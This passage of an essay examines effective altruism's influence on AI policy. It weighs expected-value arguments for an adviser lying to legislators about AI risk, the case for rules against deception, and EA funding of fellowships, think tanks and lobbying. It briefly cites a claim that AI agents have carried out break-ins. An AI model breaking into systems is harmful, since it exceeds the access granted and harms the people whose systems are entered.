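At a 5 percent chance of exposure, she would lie whether or not she counted future people. At 9 percent, she would tell the truth if she counted only the living, since 80 lives don't outweigh the wrong of lying, but she would lie if she also counted future people. At 10 percent, she should tell the truth either way, and counting future people gives her a far stronger reason to. So critics are only partly right that vast stakes favour deception. A larger *V* makes the ordinary objection to lying matter less by comparison, but it also multiplies the damage if the lie is exposed, and it can never justify a lie that is expected to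 do more harm than good.

Vast stakes make the most difference to whether a lie is justified when the lie would achieve very little. Suppose a lie lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a billion and nobody could ever expose it. In expectation, it saves eight people now alive, far fewer than the 1,000 needed to justify it. If future people are included, it saves about 1,008, which is just enough. A longtermist who reasoned this way might therefore tell small lies that nobody else would think worthwhile.

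The adviser has to guess every number in the formula, and she has a motive to guess in her own favour. A person who wants to lie will probably underestimate her chance of getting caught. She may also consider only the damage to her own credibility, although exposure would hurt her colleagues' too. If *d* were a hundred times *b*, the chance of exposure would have to be under 1 percent for the formula to favour lying. *b* is positive only if she is right that the law would make people safer, and if she is wrong, her lie has misled people who might have corrected her.

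An effective altruist who decides whether to lie by calculating expected value can also end up lying for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it holds that, for any certain good, some tiny chance of a much larger good is better. Anyone who multiplies value by probability and sets no upper limit on value has a fanatical theory. If 10³⁰ people might live in the future, a lie with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of saving them would save 10 billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. Nobody can tell a probability of 1 in 10²⁰ from one of 1 in 10³⁰, so her decision would rest on a number she had more or less made up.

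She can avoid this problem by capping the value of the future or by ignoring very small probabilities, but both have drawbacks. For example, a person who ignores every risk below one in 500,000 would ignore each of a million separate one-in-a-million risks, though together they create a 63 percent chance of disaster. Effective altruists have not settled on an answer. Singer recalls that some of them argued that the loss of all future generations would far outweigh any short-term concern, but members are split on risk-neutrality.

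*The Economist* blames temperament in part. It says that an argument with an intolerable conclusion must contain a hidden mistake, and that effective altruists tend to enjoy such conclusions instead of looking for the mistake. The magazine offers no survey to support this generalisation about thousands of people, but looking for the mistake is good advice. An adviser who calculates that she should deceive Congress is safer if she takes that result as a sign that she has gone wrong.

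### Firm rules and side constraints

Many effective altruists reply that none of this describes them. MacAskill's definition of effective altruism leaves room for side constraints, and he told Mounk, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, that people confuse the movement's basic ideas with more controversial ones like utilitarianism. The writer Michael Nielsen observes that the usual descriptions of effective altruism, such as doing "the most good possible", are maximising if taken literally, but that many members back away from this, so he speaks of different strengths of effective altruism. Even for members who lean towards consequentialism, leaning that way is very different from being willing to lie.

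A side constraint against lying protects outsiders best if it has no exceptions, because then no value of *V* can outweigh it. But many people who believe in constraints would break them to avert a catastrophe. Hooker, for example, thinks people should follow the moral code that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted it. He condemns Sidgwick's secret morality as duplicity that would be wrong even if it did the most good, yet his code includes a rule to prevent disasters. De Lazari-Radek and Singer point out that preventing a disaster may sometimes require the duplicity he condemns. Human extinction is a disaster on any definition, so a person with fairly ordinary moral views who believed that AI was about to kill everyone might tell the same lie as a consequentialist, and her belief about AI would then be as much of a worry as her ethics.

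Consequentialists can also adopt a firm rule against lying because it works better than deciding case by case. Suppose an adviser has a hundred chances to tell a lie she thinks would do good. She is right about 80 of them, and each of those lies does one unit of good. The other 20 are discovered, and each does ten units of harm. Telling all of them would do 80 units of good and 200 of harm, so she would do better never to lie, even though most of her judgments are correct. Feeling sure doesn't help unless she feels sure only in the cases that turn out well. An adviser who understands this about herself has a reason not to calculate whether each lie is worth telling.

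Critics call following this rule against lying "rule worship", since it means refusing to lie even when a lie would clearly do more good. But the rule exists because people are unreliable judges of when a lie would do more good. This defence is weaker when a lie is unlike any that people have told before, because past misjudgments are then less relevant as evidence. Many decisions about AI could seem unprecedented in this way to the people making them.

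Moral uncertainty is another reason for constraints. Suppose someone is 70 percent confident in consequentialism and 30 percent confident that lying is wrong whatever its results. She can't just weight the two views by her confidence and add them up. If the wrong of lying has a finite weight, an enormous *V* will again outweigh it. If the weight is infinite, she couldn't tell a lie to save the world even if she were only 1 percent confident in the constraint. Bostrom and Ord have suggested that she imagine a parliament in which each view holds seats in proportion to her confidence in it. The delegates who care about honesty would give way on other matters to secure a rule against lying, and the consequentialists might well agree, because they expect few lies to do more good than harm. This supports a strong rule against deception, though perhaps one with an exception for extreme emergencies.

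The movement's organisations also promise honesty. The Centre for Effective Altruism included integrity in its 2017 guiding principles because, it said, trust, cooperation and accurate information are essential to doing good. This justifies integrity by its results, which is the kind of reasoning that worries the critics.

Some of the movement's leaders share the worry. In his September 2022 essay *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky warned that people who maximise one thing will sacrifice everything else to it, and that effective altruists don't agree on what to maximise. He was reassured that most members he knew were moderate. Two months later Bankman-Fried's company collapsed and his fraud became public. Karnofsky then wrote that he would make that part of the essay less reassuring, and that he wasn't sure how to keep the movement from attracting and encouraging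 dangerous maximisers. His warning is good evidence that the danger is real, since he helped to build the movement and had reason to play it down. It also shows that effective altruists could recognise the danger themselves.

### Whether such a rule can reassure outsiders

An honest person would promise not to lie, but so would a consequentialist who practised esoteric morality. Neither a promise nor a published code of conduct can therefore help an outsider tell them apart. This is hard on honest effective altruists, because nothing they say can clear them of suspicion. For the same reason, the theory alone is weak evidence against any particular person, and her conduct is better evidence.

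Singer suggested to Walker that trust would survive in a society made up entirely of utilitarians, because they could count on each other to do the most good. If a friend missed an appointment because she was driving a sick person to hospital, the person left waiting would approve. But this kind of trust needs a shared goal. A senator who doesn't share his adviser's goal wants to know whether what she tells him about the safety test is true, and her devotion to the goal doesn't reassure him.

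If an adviser follows a rule against lying because of its results, how much others should trust her depends on why she keeps to it. An adviser who tells the truth because she thinks someone would expose a lie will stop as soon as she feels safe. One who never calculates whether a lie would have better results, because she distrusts her own judgment, will tell the truth even when she is certain she could get away with lying. In practice, she is nearly as reliable as someone who rules out lying whatever the results.

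Outsiders usually can't tell which of the two they are dealing with, but they can influence the first. A committee can raise *q*, the chance of exposure, by asking for the data behind each claim and hearing from experts who disagree. In the example, once *q* passes 1 in 11, even an adviser with no scruples has a reason to be honest. Legislators can also raise *d* by refusing to listen to an organisation that has deceived them. Fines and personal disgrace would have less effect on a true fanatic because, like *m*, they are tiny compared with *V*.

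### The same licence under other flags

Anyone who cares enough about something can put it in place of *V*. De Lazari-Radek and Singer trace the idea back to Plato, whose Socrates proposes a "noble lie" for the good of the city. Citizens would believe they were born from the earth into classes of gold, silver and bronze, and only the rulers would know this was a myth. On the same principle, a modern official who thinks his country must beat China in AI could exaggerate Chinese progress. When Walker asked for a noble lie that had worked, Singer couldn't think of one offhand. He gave the invasion of Iraq as an example of one that had gone badly, and said he thought some of its planners knew there were no weapons of mass destruction. Successful lies tend to stay hidden, so the lack of examples proves little, but it should discourage anyone who needs the chance of exposure to be below 9 percent.

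Nationalists do have one restraint that an impartial maximiser lacks. An official who deceives his fellow citizens betrays the people he claims to serve, whereas an impartial adviser may feel no special duty to the people she advises. But officials have often persuaded themselves that deceiving the public was good for the country.

Profit is a more common motive for deception, and it requires no moral theory. A company that is about to sell shares can gain by understating the dangers of its models, whatever its founders' moral views. But its *V* is only money, so a large enough fine can make honesty more profitable. People can also have both motives. The New Republic says that longtermist effective altruism comes close to a "moral permission structure" that excuses wealth as a step towards a more just future, though it adds that this isn't true of everyone in the movement. Sidgwick's suspicion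 of groups that relax a rule for their own convenience applies here, since a person who profits from a lie will find it easier to believe that the lie also benefits humanity.

Religious believers can have even more at stake than longtermists, because salvation is supposed to last for ever, yet many of them treat lying as wrong in itself. Some Catholic moralists who held this view dealt with awkward questions by allowing "mental reservation", in which the speaker says something misleading and silently adds the words that make it true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite a Catholic textbook of medical ethics on what to tell a feverish patient who would be alarmed by his temperature. The nurse may say that it is normal today, and silently add that it is normal for someone in his condition. An adviser on AI could mislead a committee in the same way without breaking an absolute rule against lying,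 so a constraint that protects the committee has to cover false impressions as well as false statements.

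## The objection that their influence escapes democratic control

Critics object that a few rich donors decide which experts reach legislators, and that voters cannot remove those donors. They can make this objection without claiming that anyone lied or that effective altruists care about the wrong people. A committee's witnesses may all be honest, and too many of them may still owe their jobs to the same donor.

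### How a gift becomes advice

Moskovitz and Tuna put money into Coefficient Giving and their foundation, Good Ventures. Staff there choose which fellowships, think tanks and evaluators to support. Those institutions train and employ specialists, who brief officials, testify to committees or take government jobs. Voters have a say only at the last step, by electing the politicians who decide whose advice to follow.

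The best-documented example is the Horizon fellowship, which places technologists in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had effectively created Horizon the year before and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked for two congressional committees and in the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments.

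The programme has grown since. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists base salaries for the 2027 cohort, from $78,000 for junior fellows, who can go only to think tanks, to at least $190,000 for a new senior grade whose members will typically lead projects and advise senior decision-makers. Placements last up to two years. More than 90 percent of former fellows have moved into full-time policy and government jobs, so a donor who pays for a year or two may help start a whole career. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones by November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

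Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to the institute from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39 percent. Another $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from wealthy people in technology, so the filings don't show who originally gave that money.

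Critics in 2023 worried most about what fellows could work on. Open Philanthropy had written on its website that the fellows would be "drafting legislation" and educating members of Congress. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder wants particular policies. David Skaggs, who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign-policy staff through a foundation that only seemed independent.

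Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot added in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon turns away donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes, and that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. Spokespeople for Blumenthal and for Martin Heinrich, one of the three senators working with Schumer, said the senators made their own policy decisions.

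These answers address the charge that a funder gives fellows orders, but a funder can also influence policy by affecting who applies. A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's page later left out the line about shared interests, but the movement's opportunities board still listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks. Suppose half the applicants hear of the fellowship through the movement, and 70 percent of them put AI risk near the top of their concerns, compared with 20 percent of the rest. If Horizon chose fellows at random, on average 45 percent would share that priority, more than twice the share among applicants from elsewhere.

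The fellows disagree with one another. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some are sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its apocalyptic arguments. The newspaper found two who had worked on export controls, which many effective altruists support. It noted that Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow before introducing a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill, and the timing alone is weak evidence of the fellow's involvement.

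### RAND and the Biden order

Open Philanthropy gave much larger sums to think tanks. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the center's funding. Politico reported that in the spring of 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, to spend at the discretion of RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. Matheny had been CSET's founding director and had worked in the Biden White House.

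That April, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked alongside Matheny in the White House, emailed several people in another philanthropic network a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was not yet final. That may be true, but the staffers had already read a proposal for a major law that the public could not see or criticise.

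One section of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on how they trained and tested their most powerful models. In a letter for the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, cited a December 2023 Politico story saying that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for that section. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress a month earlier. A RAND spokesperson said the organization had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

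Cruz was a partisan opponent of the order, and in his letter he also accuses RAND of helping the administration censor Americans. The six matching recommendations are weak evidence on their own, because officials may have wanted the same things already. But Matheny told a RAND meeting that October that its analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". RAND seems to have helped shape the order, though how much is unclear. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so an election could undo whatever RAND had contributed to it.

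The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets outside institutions lend staff to the government. The Washington Examiner found that Matheny used it to bring Ben Buchanan from the Georgetown centre into the White House. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. Buchanan told the newspaper that he answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts.

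The same funders also help pay for journalism about AI. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the Tarbell Center, whose largest donor is Open Philanthropy, took on 16 newsroom fellows in 2025, up from seven in 2024. Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write. When a Tarbell fellow at NBC News covered a dispute involving the Future of Life Institute, NBC told readers that the institute helped fund Tarbell, but bills carry no similar disclosure of who helped draft them.

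### What is wrong with generous donors

Political philosophers have a complaint about large-scale philanthropy that applies whatever cause it funds. Rob Reich's *Just Giving* (2018) treats such philanthropy as a form of power. A foundation can carry on for as long as its endowment lasts, even if the public dislikes what it does, whereas an unpopular company loses money and an unpopular politician loses office. American donors can also deduct gifts to charity from their taxable income, so other taxpayers in effect bear part of the cost.

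Reich still sees a use for foundations, because they can wait decades for results and try ideas too uncertain for a government or a company. The public can then decide whether to adopt what works. Early spending on AI safety fits this defence well, since almost nobody else would pay for it. But the defence depends on the public judging the experiment for itself, so it is weaker when the donor who paid for the research also pays some of the people who tell legislators whether to act on it.

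Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that a gift can do a lot of good and still put people in an unequal relationship. A donor may take over a decision that belongs to the public, or treat the people she helps as unable to judge what is good for them. Theodore Lechterman similarly argues in *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022) that citizens should shape their common life together, and that they lose some of that control when private donors settle public questions at their own discretion. These arguments apply most clearly to cases like a donor running a city's schools. They apply less clearly to a fellow in a Senate office, who adds to what the senator knows but doesn't cast the vote.

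Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp applied the complaint to the study of human extinction in *Democratizing Risk* (2021). They argue that the field relies heavily on a few contested ideas, including longtermism and the hope that technology will create a vastly better future. Someone who thinks the main harm of a catastrophe is the loss of that future will rank dangers differently from someone who doesn't, so a ranking that looks technical also contains a moral choice. They think a small and unrepresentative group shouldn't make that choice for everyone, and they favour a wider range of researchers and methods that let the public take part. Cremer later wrote that people had worried that she, Kemp and their institutions would lose funding from the movement if the paper was published. If they did, dependence on a few funders could discourage criticism even when no funder asks for silence.

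### One community of experts

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how online forums and career advice draw people into AI safety, where forecasting, research and prize competitions give them shared arguments and evidence. These people then spread into companies, universities and policy organisations. The paper concludes that the community's moral convictions and claims to knowledge have become hard to separate.

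Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, drew on well over 200 interviews about AI safety, tropical diseases and lab-grown meat. They argue that effective altruists want to change who counts as an expert, as well as fund experts. For example, specialists had called certain tropical diseases "neglected" to distinguish them from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, which received more attention. An effective altruist with no background in the subject put those three back into the category because they too lacked money. One interviewee admitted that the movement's main advocates for various causes were all "self-taught". Another said that expected values in longtermism were "kind of like magic numbers". Such remarks suggest that people in the movement know its weaknesses, and the researchers also found a good deal of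 disagreement among them.

Experts' shared training can mislead a legislator even if they are all competent and honest. Suppose a senator starts out undecided about a yes-or-no question and consults five experts, each of whom has a 70 percent chance of being right. If they reached their views independently and all five agree, the probability that they are right is nearly 99 percent. If they all took their view from the same source, it is still only 70 percent, and the senator will be far too confident unless she knows that they share a source.

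### The vanguard and the oligarchs

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the American military, has made the harshest comparison. In a post on X that Yáñez-Richards reported for the news agency EFE in September 2026, he likened the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. Lenin thought workers would not get past trade unionism on their own, so a party of professional revolutionaries had to lead them. Sankar wrote that the old vanguard claimed special knowledge of the inevitable course of history, that the new one claims special knowledge of humanity's probable course, and that both conclude a small enlightened group must restrain everyone else for their own good.

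The comparison with Lenin's party is partly right, since some effective altruists do think they understand a danger that most people don't. But Lenin's party seized power, dissolved an elected assembly and banned its rivals, whereas effective altruists lobby, apply for jobs and sometimes lose votes. Most AI safety rules also restrain companies to protect other people, much as a speed limit protects pedestrians as well as drivers. People who would accept some danger to get new medicines may still object to such rules. They have a fair complaint if nobody consults them, but so do people who don't want the risk and have no say over what AI companies build.

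Sankar sees effective altruists as revolutionaries, but critics on the left see them as a closed circle of rich people. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that AI safety has become a way to spread money around an insular community through conferences, think tanks and fellowships. Using a database of grants, it calculates that Coefficient Giving granted roughly $840 million in 2025, of which about $490 million went to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development.

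About 58 percent of Moskovitz's funding goes to long-term risk and 18 percent to global health. Respondents to the movement's 2024 survey wanted almost equal shares for longtermist causes and for helping people in the near term. The categories may not match exactly, but the difference is large. Ordinary effective altruists seem to have little more control over Moskovitz's money than other citizens do.

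The New Republic goes further and claims that Silicon Valley's elite took up effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor Cohere, similarly told VentureBeat in January 2024 that people should question any worldview that makes it righteous to amass a fortune. Frosst's criticism fits someone who keeps getting richer and promises to give later, but it fits Moskovitz less well, because he and Tuna are giving their fortune away. Still, a donor gains influence by giving away hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the complaint about oligarchy is mainly about influence.

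### What the ethics adds

Reich's argument would apply just as well to a billionaire who cared about opera. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022), published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, discusses an arrangement much like Horizon's, in which the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office while he was investing heavily in AI companies. Nobody blamed that arrangement on a moral theory. A critic has to point to something in the ethics itself to show that effective altruism makes matters worse.

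Effective altruism may make its members think alike. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that effective altruists were "so homogenous in their ideology" and therefore better coordinated than groups worried about present harms. The movement's surveys show deep divisions over longtermism and tiny probabilities, but members who disagree about ants or digital minds may still give a senator the same advice about licensing. Agreement on policy matters more to democratic control than agreement on those moral questions, and it probably comes more from shared reading and funding than from the belief that everyone's welfare counts equally.

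Effective altruists' confidence in their own calculations is more closely tied to their ethics. They try to work out what would do the most good and then do it, even if most people disagree. That is admirable when they choose a charity but riskier when they try to change a nation's laws. Ian Bremmer, who runs a political risk consultancy, told VentureBeat that people who think the world might really end see all other dangers as trivial.

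Effective altruists have studied part of this danger themselves. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Bostrom and two colleagues considered a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can act alone. Suppose ten donors consider a harmful project and each has a 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one. If they err independently, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them will fund it. If funding required a majority vote, the chance would be about 1 in 7,000. This gives anyone who can act alone a reason to check with others first, even when she feels sure. It is also a reason to doubt that a single large fortune can do more good because nobody can veto its use.

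Critics also suspect that effective altruists are indifferent to procedure. A person who judges acts only by their results will value elections and open hearings for what they achieve, and may come to see them as delays if she believes time is short. Alstott's request to keep his plan off the internet is the best evidence of this in the 2023 reports, but it is a single email, and lobbyists of all kinds circulate private drafts. Effective altruists can also value open procedures because they help catch errors. Of the three candidates, misplaced confidence seems the strongest, because the movement's method encourages people to act on their own estimates.

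### Lawful, needed and outspent

Defenders reply first that all of this is legal. Citizens may fund research and lobby legislators, and critics of effective altruism do both. In September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups briefed Congress on AI's effects on civil rights. Legal influence can still be unfair if the law allows rich people too much of it, but that would be a reason to change the rules for all donors.

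They also point out that the government badly needed people who understood AI. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) describes TechCongress, a fellowship that predates Horizon and has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices. Its founder, Travis Moore, found himself "increasingly underwater" on technology issues while working for a Democratic member of the House. He copied the idea from a programme that places health professionals on Capitol Hill. Zwetsloot says government should have this expertise permanently in-house, and he hopes fellowships like his will one day be unnecessary. If Congress paid for its own specialists, it would depend less on Moskovitz and on companies' lobbyists.

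Officials were not necessarily duped, despite what some accounts imply. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that many of them had worked on AI long before effective altruists arrived in Washington, and that they were not being fooled. Congress also never passed the licensing law that several EA-linked experts recommended.

The last reply is that industry spends on influence too. A few days after Politico's report, Fortune (2023) noted that Apple's lobbying spending was up 44 percent compared with 2021 and Intel's was up 72 percent. According to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic both set new highs in the first quarter of 2026.

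Groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation are also raising money to influence elections. Hillier reports in *Capitol Hill Climbing* that Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes much AI regulation, has raised more than $125 million from donors including the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* reports that a connected group, Build American AI, launched a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy. Public First Action, which supports regulation, is tied to effective altruism mainly through Anthropic, which announced a $20 million gift to the group in February 2026.

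| Spending | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying on AI, 2025 | $130 million | Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and others |
| Coefficient Giving's grants for long-term and existential risk, 2025 | about $490 million | mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Leading the Future, raised for the 2026 elections | more than $125 million | Andreessen, Brockman and others |
| Build American AI's campaign | $10 million | a group tied to Leading the Future |
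| Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, 2026 | $20 million | Anthropic |

The rows in the table aren't equivalent, because much of Coefficient Giving's money pays for research and charitable grants can't go to candidates, while a lobbyist's fee buys direct persuasion. Still, the comparison with industry is less reassuring than defenders suggest. Opponents of regulation have far more money for elections, but the movement's main funder spent nearly four times as much on long-term risk as everyone combined spent on AI lobbying. The lobbying total also leaves out what companies spend on research and public relations.

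The two sides aren't simply industry and altruists, either. Molly White, a critic of the tech industry, says in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Meta is funding its own committees in Texas and California. Anyone who distrusts private money in AI policy has reason to distrust all these donors, so a politician who attacks only the effective altruists among them is probably objecting to their policies.

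### The money still to come

Employees of AI companies may soon have more to spend than any of these groups. In the 2026 essay *The Flood*, Leicht, who wants political money to help make AI safer, expects many of them to become very rich when their companies go public, and some to put their money into politics. If staff owned a tenth of a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's reported value, and spent 1 percent of their shares on politics, they would spend $1.5 billion, about 12 times what Leading the Future has raised. Both percentages are invented for illustration, and many of these employees are not effective altruists.

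Leicht worries that only a handful of organisations are ready to take the money, and that most of them follow the same strategy. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft bill that would have turned the strictest state rules on advanced AI into federal law, while blocking many other state laws on AI development. Leicht thought the bill would improve safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First's network, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht says the advertisements did not mention the bill's safety benefits. They linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings, and one showed a candlelight vigil for dead children.

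The group may have had good reasons to oppose the bill, and harsh advertising is normal in American politics. But Leicht fears that politicians will learn from such campaigns to avoid new ideas about AI safety, because any compromise could bring many advertisements against them. He wants donors to fund more groups with different views and to reach candidates in both parties. That would reduce the power of any one organisation, but employees of a few companies would still have far more influence over AI policy than other citizens.

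## The case against judging people by their moral views

Defenders of effective altruists complain that critics attack the people instead of answering their arguments. *The Economist* agrees, although it finds some of the movement's conclusions repugnant. Its editorial in Hindustan Times says opponents of AI "doomerism" find it easier to "play the nerd than the ball".

Singer has replied to the Trump administration twice, first in the newspaper column described earlier and then in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). In the second piece, he rejects "bad faith attacks" on people who, he says, have done more for the world's poor and for animals than their attackers have. He cites GiveWell's estimate that the donations it directed will save over 340,000 lives. He puts those donations at $1.4 billion in this piece and at more than $2.6 billion in the column.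 He contrasts the lives saved with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which he says have probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. He adds that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people want, and that recent break-ins by AI agents support that warning.

The comparison with foreign aid is a reason to doubt the administration's concern for human life, but it doesn't answer the charge. If pointing to people's morals can't refute them, that applies to Singer's critics as well as to effective altruists. Singer's point about AI is more useful, because a history of accurate warnings is relevant to whether to believe the next one.

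The philosopher Richard Chappell (2023) defends effective altruism in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*. He describes its core as "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits", meaning that promoting everyone's welfare is deeply important and should be one of a person's central projects. Like MacAskill, he leaves room for rules against lying, and he also allows special duties to one's own community. Chappell thinks nobody can reasonably reject an idea this mild. In a forum discussion of the paper, he suspected that critics had nothing to offer except insinuation and "political" critique, but at least one reader strongly disagreed.

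Chappell defends the mild core of effective altruism but doesn't address whether a legislator should trust a particular effective altruist. He says that whether critics describe actual effective altruists accurately is of limited philosophical interest, and that of course nobody should defer to them blindly. But a witness before a committee may believe a good deal more than the core, so defenders also need arguments about the people themselves.

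### Everyone in policy has moral commitments

If everyone in AI policy has moral views, it seems arbitrary to distrust only effective altruists for theirs. The "Americanism" that the Pentagon prefers to effective altruism is a moral view, and so is the belief that faster economic growth is worth some danger. David Sacks, who blames the public's distrust of AI on effective altruist billionaires, was a venture capitalist before he advised Trump, as Fortune notes, and presumably has moral views of his own.

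An adviser with no moral views couldn't recommend anything. She could report that a testing rule would cost companies $200 million a year and lower the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. To say whether the rule was worth it, she would have to decide how much safety matters compared with money.

This is an argument against double standards, so a legislator could satisfy it by distrusting everyone equally. She could also make the same allowance for every adviser's moral views, as legislators often do. A senator who asks a Catholic bishop about embryo research expects him to oppose it, and doesn't treat his opposition as new information about the science. She can treat an effective altruist's support for AI testing the same way without insulting him.

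A critic can also argue that singling out effective altruists is not arbitrary, by naming something in their views that matters to the job and that other people's views lack. Counting trillions of future people is a fair candidate, since it could lead an official to demand sacrifices that other officials would not. A willingness to lie for a great cause is a weaker candidate because nationalists can have it too, so a fair rule would apply to anyone who would deceive Congress for a good end.

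Administration officials have mostly not tried to meet this standard. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted by Nolan and Forlini, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm" the military. Anthropic had refused in February to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that can operate without human intervention. Singer suspects the administration targeted the company because of this refusal. The complaint that a supplier shouldn't dictate terms to an army is reasonable, but it would apply equally to a firm run by Quakers, so it gives no reason to single out effective altruists.

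### An argument stands whoever makes it

Samuel Johnson compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which flies just as hard when a child shoots it. If an effective altruist gives her evidence and reasoning, a listener can examine both and ignore her motives.

For example, a reader can look for the weak point in one of Chappell's own arguments without knowing anything about Chappell. In 2016 the head of Oxfam GB objected that choosing programmes by cost-effectiveness would abandon children in places like South Sudan, where it is hard to get them into school. Chappell replies that if the same money could educate 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing South Sudan abandons 900 more children. The reader might object that South Sudanese children are worse off and so should count for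 more. Each would have to count for more than ten times as much as a child in Bangladesh to change the answer, and the reader can decide whether she believes that.

Some people who dislike effective altruism still agree that people shouldn't be judged by their moral views. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* calls the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism, which it abbreviates as ERL, a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas". Its writer admits that the number of AI "doomers" who hold these ideas gives him pause, but he adds that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine". AlgorithmWatch also addresses the arguments themselves. It takes long-term risks seriously, but thinks that talk of superintelligence diverts attention from highly capable models that already need governing.

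The same approach works for statements by the movement's own representatives. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP, in a report carried by Khaleej Times, that global health has for many years received much more money than AI. He has an obvious interest in saying so while the movement is under attack over AI, but that matters little because anyone can look at the grants. Most of the money Coefficient Giving granted in 2025 went to long-term risk, which is evidence against his claim. Robinson may be counting other donors, such as the many people who give through GiveWell, and if so, adding up their gifts would settle the question.

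### When listeners have to take someone's word

A legislator can't check everything she hears about AI. When Coxon left Anthropic, his warning was partly about what the people building AI believed, which outsiders can't observe directly. An evaluator may describe tests that a company won't publish, and a forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe may be unable to explain every judgment behind that number. All three are asking listeners to believe them, so it is fair to ask about their motives, just as lawyers cross-examine witnesses about bias.

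How much bias matters depends on how often the speaker raises false alarms. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and an adviser who has seen the unpublished tests warns her about it. The adviser gives a warning for 95 percent of dangerous models. If she gives one for only 5 percent of safe models, then out of 1,000 models she will give warnings for 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 45 of the 900 safe ones. She is right in 95 of those 140 warnings, so the senator should now think the chance of danger is about 68 percent.

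If *p* is the senator's starting probability, *h* is how often the adviser warns about dangerous models and *f* is how often she warns about safe ones, the probability of danger after a warning is *ph* / [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*]. The table keeps *p* at 10 percent and *h* at 95 percent.

| How often she warns about safe models | Correct warnings per 1,000 models | Chance of danger if she warns | Chance of danger if she doesn't |
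|---|---|---|---|
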